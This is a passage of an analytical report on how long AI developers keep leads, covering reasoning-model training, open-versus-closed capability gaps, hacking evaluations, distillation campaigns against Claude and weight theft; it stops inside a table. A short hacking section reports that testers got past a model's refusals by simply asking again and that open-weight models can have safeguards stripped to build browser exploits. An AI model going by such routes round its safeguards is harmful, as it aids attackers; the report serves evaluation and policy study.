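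Reinforcement learning can improve a model's written reasoning when a computer can check the answer. The developer collects mathematics problems with known solutions, or programming tasks with tests for correct code. The model tries each problem several times, writing out its reasoning. Each attempt gets a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the words of successful attempts more likely and the words of failed ones less likely. Nobody has to show the model how to reason. A wordy wrong answer gets no reward, whereas ChatGPT's reward came from a network that imitated human judges, who could prefer a wordy answer to a true one.

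The Chinese company DeepSeek published a simple rule for how strongly each attempt should count:

strength = (*r* − *m*) / *s*

Here *r* is the attempt's reward, *m* is the average reward for all attempts at the same problem, and *s* is the standard deviation of those rewards, a measure of how much they vary. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure earns 0, and the model succeeds in two of eight attempts. Then *m* is 0.25 and *s* is 0.43, so each success counts +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If it succeeds in seven of eight, each success counts only +0.38, so the model learns more from a success when successes are rare. If all eight attempts fail, their rewards are identical and the model learns nothing, so the method works only on a model that already succeeds sometimes.

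As training goes on, the model's written reasoning usually gets longer. The model starts to check its steps and go back when something looks wrong, because attempts that do this reach the right answer more often.

### What OpenAI kept secret

In a post on inside information at AI companies, Buck estimates that OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months. The count starts in November 2023, when the press reported that an OpenAI project called Q* could solve school mathematics problems. Outsiders don't know how good Q* was then. OpenAI may have had the method working before November, but it probably kept a model as good as o1 secret for less than ten months.

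OpenAI also did not keep its work completely secret. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI had revealed its direction by publishing a paper on rewarding the individual steps of a model's reasoning and by hiring Noam Brown, a researcher known for programs that play poker. Cloutier and colleagues write that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on giving models more computing time to answer.

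At o1's launch, OpenAI reported that the model solved 74 per cent of the problems on a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, compared with 12 per cent for GPT-4o, the company's previous flagship. It also published a chart showing that scores rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. Rivals learned from this that the method worked and was worth further spending. OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data and algorithm. It also hid o1's working from users, showing them only a summary, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

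Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew the method. If so, OpenAI had a lead without knowing it. A lab in that position sees no reason to use its lead time for safety, because it believes any delay will let a competitor overtake it.

### The first copies

| Date | Reasoning model | Months since o1's preview | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview | 2.3 | Anyone, on DeepSeek's website |
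| 28 November 2024 | Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview | 2.5 | Anyone, with open weights |
| 19 December 2024 | Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 3.2 | Anyone, as an experiment |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 | Anyone, with open weights |
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.4 | Anyone, on Anthropic's computers |

The first copy of OpenAI's o1 reasoning model appeared ten weeks after its release. A model with open weights followed a week later, before any American rival had released one. With GPT-3, more than two years passed between OpenAI's paper and a similar model that anyone could download.

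DeepSeek-R1 mattered most because DeepSeek also published the method. It started from DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary language model it had released a month before. In a first experiment, it used only reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and the model's score on the olympiad qualifying exam rose from about 16 per cent to over 70. But the model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched languages halfway. For R1 itself, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the model on several thousand readable examples and then applied reinforcement learning. It fine-tuned the model again, largely on R1's own successful attempts, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. The paper also described two approaches that had failed, which saved imitators from trying them.

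R1 also took relatively little compute to train. Epoch AI estimates that an improved version from May 2025 took 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in total, about a fifth of its estimate for GPT-4. Training DeepSeek-V3 accounts for about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> of these, so teaching it to reason added only about a fifth more compute, an amount within reach of any company that had a good language model.

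How long R1 took to match o1 depends on the test. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a general index of AI progress and found R1 level with the best closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) of 130 days earlier, the day o1's preview was released. Cloutier and colleagues ran a set of difficult benchmarks themselves and found R1 still 12 points behind. On their tests, the May version of R1 closed the gap, eight and a half months after the preview.

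DeepSeek had published its rule for weighting attempts in February 2024, in a paper on mathematics, so o1's launch that September gave it a reason to push harder on something it was already doing. Stability AI was similarly well prepared when DALL-E 2 appeared. OpenAI's secrecy before o1's launch therefore seems to have given it more time than its secrecy afterwards. If Buck's estimate is right, OpenAI had the method for about a year before the first copy appeared, and rivals did not know that it worked until the last ten weeks.

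### Measuring the gap today

Since R1, people have mostly measured leads by comparing the best open models with the best closed ones. Epoch AI has compared them on general ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compare them on hacking skills. Raschka counts the days between individual releases.

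| What was measured | When | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| General index, Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| General index, Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| Nine public benchmarks | First half of 2026 | 4–6 |
| Eight private benchmarks | First half of 2026 | 8–10 |
| Hacking, AISI | July 2026 | 4–7 |
| Hacking, Barry | October 2026 | 6–7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on its release, Raschka | November 2026 | 2 (64 days) |
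| Amazon Ergo on its release, Raschka | December 2026 | 6 (175 days) |

Epoch AI estimates that from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open models were on average four months behind the best models of any kind. It combined many benchmarks into one score and, for each day, found the last date on which the best open model available would have matched the best model of any kind. To allow for error, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the results, and counted the open model as a match if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of those trials. This rule is generous, and the average gap rose to six months when Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher. For example, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Both scores are uncertain by several points,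 so the generous rule could treat the two models as equal.

The gap in points also suggests a longer delay. Open models trailed by an average of 8 points in 2026, up from Epoch AI's figure of 7 for the earlier period. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap equals almost seven months of progress at the frontier.

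Private benchmarks show the longest gaps between closed and open models because developers can't download the questions and tune their models to them. The time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing the same is nearly twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. Both gaps were shortest around R1's release in January 2025 and have grown since. Part of the difference between them may be an error, since testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, where faults can lower a model's score. Even so, the private gap is probably closer to what a user would notice. Cloutier and colleagues report that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their own tests, yet they still prefer Fable for daily work.

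Raschka's 64 days is the shortest gap in the table because it counts only to the day the best open model came out. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model equalled Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days before. Kimi was still the best open model on 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The lag shrinks with each strong open release and then grows by a day every day until the next one. Epoch AI averages over all those days, so its figure would be higher than Raschka's even if both used the same scores.

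Cloutier and colleagues think open developers are catching up faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras and find that the time open developers need to match each era's first leading closed model has roughly halved from one era to the next. It took them 8.5 months in the reasoning era and 4.8 months in the current era, in which models work as agents. But the 4.8-month figure depends on counting from the release of Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher on the same tests, and open models needed six months to pass it. The halving is also a weak basis for a forecast because it rests on only three eras.

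### Hacking skills

For safety, the gap in one dangerous skill matters more than the average gap across all skills. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack inside a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. Open models may be worse at carrying out a long plan than at the separate skills involved, although AISI has few such networks and treats this result as weaker evidence.

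The gap AISI measured between open and closed models had been 6 to 10 months in 2025 and had since narrowed. But AISI warned that open models might not soon repeat the sudden jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026. CAISI, AISI's counterpart in the American government, separately found GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". By October Z.ai had a better model, GLM-5.3. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give it 160 on Epoch AI's index of hacking skills, compared with 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview. The newest closed models had reached 171.

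A model that trails by half a year can still do harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 used published security fixes for the Firefox browser to build working attacks on six versions of it, for about $1,000 each. The developers had not yet sent those fixes to users. AISI found that the safeguards on such models did little to stop testers. One model occasionally refused a task, and the testers simply asked again.

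### Why release dates understate a lead

All these measurements count from release dates, so they leave out hidden leads. The lead between working systems is

true lead = public gap + leader's delay − rival's delay

where each delay runs from the end of training to release. Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Claude Fable 5's score about 148 days after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026. Cloutier and colleagues reckon that Anthropic took 114 days to bring Fable to market, on the assumption that its training ended in mid-February. If Moonshot took 30 days to release Kimi, Anthropic's lead was 148 + 114 − 30, or 232 days, which is over seven months instead of five.

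The leader's delay is usually longer, because a company that is ahead has more time to test. It can also keep its best model private, which leaves that model out of the comparison. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its figures may be too low.

Competition has shortened these delays since OpenAI held GPT-4 for seven months before releasing it. Buck guesses that, for safety purposes, working inside a leading company is now worth about as much as seeing everything outsiders will know in two and a half months. Staff Buck asked gave similar answers. But Buck expects secrecy to return if one company gets well ahead, for instance by using its own AI to speed up its research. That company could use its best models privately and would have little reason to release them, so public measurements would miss most of its lead.

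### How long Claude Mythos stayed ahead

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying customers on 23 April. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compares the two. The tests included six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and also the sixth once AISI lifted a limit on how much the model could write. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Mythos succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3. Mythos also completed a second simulated attack that no model had completed before.

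OpenAI had nearly matched Mythos within weeks of the announcement, and probably within two months of Anthropic's staff first using it. AISI had tested a later, stronger version of Mythos than the one Anthropic first gave it, so GPT-5.5 was probably even closer to the original. OpenAI can't have copied Mythos that quickly. Both companies had been improving the same kind of model at the same time, much as Whittle and von Ohain had both developed jet engines, and no restriction by one could have held back the other.

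The restriction on Mythos still kept one very capable model away from most attackers and gave defenders with access a head start. Anthropic began selling a closely related model, Fable 5, in June, so defenders had weeks before the public could buy something similar. They had at least six months before anyone could download a comparable model and strip out its safeguards, since no open model had reached Mythos Preview's score on Epoch AI's hacking index by mid-October, six months after the announcement.

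### Google falls behind and catches up

Leads among the largest American companies are short, but one of them can still fall behind for months. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led a widely used index of AI models by four points (Dias, 2026, *Nothing is on Fire at Google*). Google promised a successor for June but missed the date, reportedly because the model was not good enough at programming and a change to its training data had not helped. *Inside Google's frantic push to close the AI gap* (TechCentral, 2026) describes how Mythos and OpenAI's updates had left Google trying to catch up.

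In August, Google concentrated its AI leadership in California after delays and departures. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) puts Google's planned investment for the year at $205 billion. On Epoch AI's general index, a new Google model in early September scored 157, the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro in February. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google gave to partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October, scored 166. That matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was about a month old, and was three points behind the leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three points is less than three months of progress at the frontier's usual pace.

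Google released three more Gemini 4 models by 18 November. The last, Neon, scored 61 on one general index, against 59 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5, according to 凤凰网's *50天推出4款模型，谷歌想当“造物主”了？* (2026). By then Anthropic had moved on to Claude Fable 5.2. A week earlier, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that it had set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index.

Google could outspend almost anyone, so a lack of money doesn't explain why it lost half a year. An inventor might gain months over a particular rival because that rival makes a mistake, but at least one of Anthropic and OpenAI kept making progress when Google stalled.

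### Whether Chinese labs will fall further behind

China's best developers publish their weights, so how far they trail the frontier largely determines how soon anyone can download a frontier capability. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that they could end up as much as nine months behind their competitors, citing export controls, Chinese chips and chip software that are still maturing, and a crackdown on distillation. Bogaart and colleagues report that the United States has received 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing capacity since 2022, and China about 10 per cent.

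Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best evidence on the other side, since Moonshot built it under the same export controls and came within 64 days of the frontier on a general index. On private benchmarks, however, open models were already eight to ten months behind earlier in the year, so a nine-month gap on those tests would not be new.

Open models won't necessarily fall further behind even if Chinese companies do. Amazon published the weights of Ergo on 1 December, and Raschka found it about six months behind the best closed models. As long as an American company with plenty of chips is willing to publish the weights of such a model, a wider gap between the US and China would delay open copies of a new capability by a few months at most.

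## How techniques pass between labs that no longer publish

Most leading companies no longer publish their best methods, but rivals still learn them in other ways. OpenAI never published how it trained o1, yet the first copy appeared ten weeks after the model's release.

| Channel | What a rival gets | How fast | Can a secretive inventor close it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and code | The idea and the recipe | Google copied AlexNet within five months of the contest results | Yes |
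| Staff moves | The idea, the recipe and practical skill | As soon as the new job starts, or up to a year later under a non-compete clause | Partly |
| Hints | Proof that something works, and sometimes the idea | The first copy of o1 took ten weeks | Yes, until it announces or releases something |
| Independent discovery | Nothing, because the rival does the work itself | The rival may already have it | No |
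| Distillation | Training data | Rivals can start on the day of release | Yes, by letting no outsider use the model |
| Leaks and theft | Anything, including finished weights | LLaMA's weights leaked after a week | Partly, at a high cost |

If a lab publishes nothing and lets nobody outside use its system, rivals can't learn its techniques from papers or distillation, and they get few hints. The techniques can still spread if staff leave, if someone breaks into the lab's computers, or if another lab has the same idea.

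### From open papers to secrecy

Google published the transformer's code in 2017, and OpenAI still published GPT-3's training settings in 2020. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, data and training method, citing competition and safety. With o1, it also hid the model's written reasoning.

Google DeepMind became more secretive too. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which relays a Financial Times story, describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers also often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026) reports that papers that might expose weaknesses in Google's products also became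 harder to publish. That is a loss for safety, since other developers' systems may have the same weaknesses.

A six-month embargo adds at most six months to a hidden lead, and less if the idea gets out some other way. Six months is still a long time in this field, since the best open models trail the frontier by only about four to ten months, depending on the test.

Some companies still publish. DeepSeek released R1's method and weights in January 2025, and Epoch AI reports that Baidu then gave up its commitment to closed models, citing DeepSeek's example. By April 2026 Alibaba seemed to be moving toward closed models, and Meta reportedly planned to keep its next model closed at first. A technique becomes public as soon as one company that has it publishes it, so its inventor can keep it secret only until a rival that is willing to publish catches up.

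### Staff moves

People who change jobs take with them knowledge that papers leave out, such as which approaches failed and how to rescue a failing training run. All eight people who wrote the transformer paper left Google within about six years. Most of them started companies, and Łukasz Kaiser joined OpenAI in 2021. Noam Shazeer left the same year to run Character.AI, a chatbot start-up. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to get him back, along with key colleagues and the start-up's technology (Haranas, 2026, *OpenAI Hires Google Gemini AI Guru*). In June 2026 he moved to OpenAI.

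Anyone could already read about the transformer, so the first departures did not spread it. Shazeer's second departure is a better test of whether researchers carry techniques between labs, because he had been co-leading Gemini, Google's main language model, while Google was guarding its methods.

John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left Google for Anthropic within a day of Shazeer's exit, and two AlphaFold colleagues followed. Nolan reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Thirteen of the 29 people named on the AlphaFold 2 paper had left DeepMind.

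Outsiders can't tell how much knowledge the newly hired researchers brought to these companies. Trade-secret law forbids them to take documents or reveal confidential methods. But they still remember which approaches worked, and a researcher can save a new employer months by steering it away from ones that failed.

The leading company seems to lose few people. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers for every one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the spring of 2023 to about 2 in the summer of 2026, as it struggled to keep up. A company that invents a new paradigm might therefore keep nearly all its staff for a while.

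Secrecy could make it harder for a lab to keep its researchers. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, points out that DeepMind lost staff at the same time as it tightened its publication rules, although staff also blamed low morale and better pay elsewhere. Investors can also draw researchers away. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, left DeepMind and raised $1.1 billion for a new company, Ineffable Intelligence. Someone who knew how to build the next paradigm could probably raise at least as much.

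Some employers use non-compete clauses, which bar people from joining a rival for a fixed time after they leave. California has refused to enforce them since 1872, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters there. British courts will enforce a reasonable one, and DeepMind is based in London. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports that some senior researchers had to spend a year on paid leave. A year is longer than OpenAI's lead with o1, so a non-compete could significantly delay a technique's spread from a lab in London, but not from one in San Francisco.

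### Hints and independent discovery

Once rivals know that something works, they can often rebuild it from very little information. David Baker's laboratory had a weaker version of AlphaFold 2 running within five and a half months of a short talk on it. Copying can also take less compute than inventing. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 used about a tenth of o1's training compute, though its figure for o1 is speculative. The inventor also runs experiments that fail, and a copier that knows roughly what to try can skip many of them.

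A lab can avoid giving hints about a technique by announcing nothing, but once it releases a product, others can learn something from how the product behaves. Anyone who used o1 could see, without knowing the details, that it spent longer on a problem before answering and did better as a result. The press and rivals can also pick up clues from the people a company hires or from staff who talk.

Secrecy doesn't prevent independent discovery. OpenAI nearly matched Claude Mythos within weeks without copying it. The leading companies use similar chips, read the same papers and hire from one another, so they tend to notice the same opportunities at about the same time. Cottier estimated that without OpenAI's papers, another developer would have needed about six months to discover what GPT-3 showed. Even perfect secrecy protects an inventor's lead only until someone else has the same idea. That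 could take longer for an approach most researchers dismiss, since fewer people would be trying it.

### How distillation works

In distillation, the model that learns is called the student, and the model whose outputs it learns from is the teacher. In the original version, which Geoffrey Hinton and two Google colleagues described in 2015, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible answer. For a language model, training reduces

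loss = −Σ *T*(*w*) × ln *S*(*w*)

Here *T*(*w*) is the probability the teacher gives to *w* as the next word, *S*(*w*) is the student's, and Σ is the sum over all words. Suppose a sentence begins "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives Canberra 0.90, Sydney 0.07 and Melbourne 0.03. A student that gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.76. The loss is lowest, at 0.39, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

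Companies that sell access to a model usually show only the words it writes. A rival can still collect many questions and answers and fine-tune its own model to predict the answers. The loss for each word is then −ln *S*(*w*), where *w* is the word the teacher wrote. This version needs more examples, because each one shows a single choice instead of all the probabilities.

A rival lab could train an ordinary transformer on the outputs of a model with a different architecture, and so gain some of a new paradigm's abilities without knowing the method behind them. How much would carry over is unknown.

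Distillation suits reasoning particularly well because a teacher model's worked solution shows the student model every step, even on problems too hard for the student to learn from by reinforcement learning. When DeepSeek released R1, it also released smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family that it had fine-tuned on R1's outputs. The table shows Epoch AI's comparison of the models' scores, in per cent. For R1, it lists the 37 billion weights used for each word, out of 671 billion in total.

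| Model | Weights in use | Mathematics olympiad qualifying exam | Other competition mathematics | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen, large | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen, medium | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen, small | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

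The largest student kept about nine-tenths of R1's score on the qualifying exam, and the smallest kept just over a third. On the science questions, the smallest model did not score much above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. Small models can store fewer facts, and science questions require many. Anson Ho of Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundredth of its teacher's size could keep the same broad range of abilities.

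### What the Americans allege and how China replies

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its model Claude, which it does not sell in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. The companies mainly wanted Claude's skill at programming, using tools and working as an agent. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against written criteria, so that Claude could serve as a reward model in DeepSeek's reinforcement learning.

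Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a House of Representatives committee, according to Just Security.

By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since February. It attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days. Some of the increase may come from better detection.

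The American government joined in on 8 September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' work and think the Chinese government probably knew about it. They advise American companies to look for suspicious accounts, share information about them and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Three weeks later OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

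China's foreign ministry called the claims unfounded and credited Chinese progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. It had said in July that many American companies distil Chinese models. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) add that the advisory contains no evidence.

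The accused companies have said less. When *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) covered an earlier accusation in June, Alibaba had not answered the same newspaper's questions. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that outside researchers defended Moonshot after American officials accused it of distilling Claude to build Kimi K3. The researchers pointed to a lack of evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

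Some of the advisory's details don't fit its conclusions. It lists Claude 3.7 and GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but both came out after the original R1, so they can only have helped with later versions. The agencies also write that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, and researchers were arguing about K3 by 23 July. Six weeks is long enough to improve the last stage of training, but most of K3's training must have come earlier.

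The American think tank SCSP wants stronger protection against distillation, but its *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* describes the counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified, and grants that Chinese engineers have made real advances. By SCSP's reading of Epoch AI's general index, the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by about 26 points in September 2023, 3 points in January 2025 and 9 points in November 2025. Most of the catching up therefore happened before or soon after late 2024, when the agencies say the campaigns were under way, and the gap then grew. Distillation may have kept the gap from growing more, but it probably wasn't the main reason the gap narrowed, unless Chinese companies were distilling on a large scale earlier than the agencies allege.

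Anthropic also has an interest in the argument, because it supports export controls on chips and says that distillation makes them look less effective than they are. Still, its description is detailed, and it traced some of the user accounts to particular researchers. The companies very likely did collect Claude's answers in bulk, but the evidence that their progress depends mainly on those answers is much weaker.

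### How much distillation saves

Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute a lab needs several-fold, but not by enough to close a tenfold gap in computing power. The evidence for this is patchy. Distilling R1 into the Qwen models cut the compute needed for a given score several-fold on the science questions and by a factor of hundreds or more on competition mathematics. Ho suspects that such different results reflect the tests more than general ability.

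Broader comparisons suggest smaller savings. Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used distillation among other techniques, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as much text. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini is probably several times cheaper to run than GPT-5, and people comparing their answers preferred the full model only about 56 per cent of the time. But small models like GPT-5-mini do worse on questions that need a lot of factual knowledge.

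The earlier formula for a poorer rival's wait can include such a saving. If distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of *d*, the wait becomes

*t* = ln(*k* / *d*) / ln *g*

where *k* is how many times more chips the leader has, and *g* is the yearly improvement from software. With a tenfold gap and threefold yearly progress, the wait is 25 months without distillation. A threefold saving cuts it to 13 months.

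A rival can get enough data to distil a model. About 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have got 100 billion from Claude. But to make a model reason well across many tasks, a rival will probably still need its own large-scale reinforcement learning. Distillation can give the model a good enough start that it solves some of the problems in that training and has successes to learn from.

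Distillation requires access to a model's outputs, so outsiders can't distil a model they can't use. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it keeps from the general public. Even so, according to Ruberry, Anthropic was warning by the end of September that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos at hacking.

NSA, CISA and FBI allege that by mid-2026 Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from another model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public, and it was nearly as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. Distillation does not transfer a model's safeguards, but Anthropic found in its own experiments that distilling a frontier model can help a student model gain dangerous biological or hacking skills, even when the examples contain little about either.

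Holding back a model therefore prevents distillation only while no comparable model is on sale. The inventor of a new paradigm would be better placed than Anthropic was with Mythos, because at first no comparable model would exist. It could prevent distillation completely by selling nothing, but it would give up the income.

### Leaks and theft

A rival that steals a model's weights gets the finished system. GPT-3's 175 billion weights would take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on a portable drive. RAND, an American research institute, calls a developer's weights its "crown jewels" because they embody all the data, algorithms and computing that went into training.

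The best-known court cases involve secrets rather than model weights. In 2016 Anthony Levandowski left Google's self-driving car project after copying about 14,000 files, and Uber soon bought his start-up. Google's sister company Waymo sued Uber, which settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million. In 2022 Linwei Ding, a Google engineer with ties to Chinese technology companies, began copying files about the company's AI chips and data centres. He took more than a thousand before Google found out in late 2023, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. Courts can punish theft and perhaps deter it, but these cases took years to resolve, so they could not have protected a lead of a few months.

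Better security can make model weights harder to steal. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by RAND and the security firm Irregular, lists 38 distinct ways to attack them and describes five levels of security. A company at level 1 can stop amateurs. Level 3 is meant to stop organised criminals and dishonest insiders, and level 5 is meant to stop a government that has made the company its top target. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier laboratories were between levels 2 and 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4.

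If that is still roughly right, a determined government could probably steal a frontier model, much as Soviet spies got the plans for the plutonium bomb. Isolated computers and strict limits on who can see what would make theft harder, but they also slow down the researchers. A start-up with a new paradigm could protect its model more easily if the model were small enough to train and keep on a few machines. But it might also have much weaker security than the big companies, at least until it realised how important its discovery was.

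## How long the inventor of a new paradigm could stay ahead

In nine of the eleven AI cases below, a rival matched or nearly matched the breakthrough within a year of its announcement. The table counts months from the day outsiders learned of each system. Adding the hidden lead to another column gives the time since the inventor first had the system working. A dash means there is no clear date.

| System and announcement | Hidden lead | First copy | Parity | Open weights | Mass product |
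|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, October 2012 | A few | 5 | 13 | 13 | 7 |
| AlphaGo, January 2016 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 27 | None in four years |
| Transformer, June 2017 | – | 0 | 0 | 16 | 28 |
| GPT-2, February 2019 | – | 3 | 6 | 6 | – |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 26 | 30 |
| AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | At least 4 | 5.5 | 24 | 7 | – |
| DALL-E 2, April 2022 | – | 1–2 | 1–2 | 5 | 3 |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | – | 0 | Up to 3.5 | 4 | 0 |
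| GPT-4, March 2023 | 7 | – | 9–12 | – | 0 |
| o1, September 2024 | Up to 10 | 2 | 4–8.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 1 | Under 1 | Under 1 (nearly) | Over 6 | 2 |

The median time to parity is about six months. Some of the shortest times are poor evidence of how fast competitors can copy a breakthrough, because they were already building much the same thing as DALL-E 2, ChatGPT and Mythos.

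*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) includes an earlier table of this kind to support its case for government oversight. Its five "times to proliferate" range from "immediate" to about two years, but they measure different events. The seven months from GPT-3 to DeepMind's Gopher and the two years from AlphaFold 2 to OpenFold, a free program of similar ability, are how long others took to match the original. The three months from ChatGPT to Alpaca are the time to a weaker copy, and LLaMA's one week is how long its weights took to leak. StyleGAN, an Nvidia program that generates photorealistic faces, counts as immediate because Nvidia gave it away, although the release came two months after the StyleGAN paper.

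Anderljung and colleagues also wrote that other developers commonly reproduce or improve on a newly announced result within one to two years. That estimate now looks too long, since only AlexNet and AlphaFold 2 went unmatched for more than a year after they were announced.

### Adding up the stages

A new paradigm has no track record, but we can estimate its inventor's lead by adding up what a rival has to get through:

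lead = time kept secret + time to recognise the method + time to rebuild it + final training run + time to release

With GPT-3, OpenAI had an 11-month lead over DeepMind, and it kept the model secret for the first four months. OpenAI and Meta each took about three months to start such a project and train a model. If DeepMind worked at a similar pace, it spent the other four months not yet convinced that the project was worth doing. DeepMind disclosed its model, Gopher, a year after training it, 23 months after OpenAI's lead began.

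Adding up the lengths of the stages usually overestimates the lead, because the stages overlap. A few engineers can start rebuilding a method while their managers still doubt it. A rival may also have started before the announcement, as DeepSeek did when it published its rule for weighting attempts seven months before o1. The release stage matters only for dangers that come from wide use.

Another developer may also have the same idea independently, so the lead lasts only until a rival copies the method or someone else invents it, whichever happens first. Cottier estimated the time to independent invention at about six months for GPT-3, with a range of 1 to 18 months.

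### Three illustrations

The following estimates are illustrations, not forecasts. Their ranges, in months, come from the earlier cases where there is one to draw on.

| Stage | Cheap method, published at once | Costly method, kept secret in a large laboratory | Cheap method, kept secret by a small team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept secret | 1–3 | 4–10 | 1–18 |
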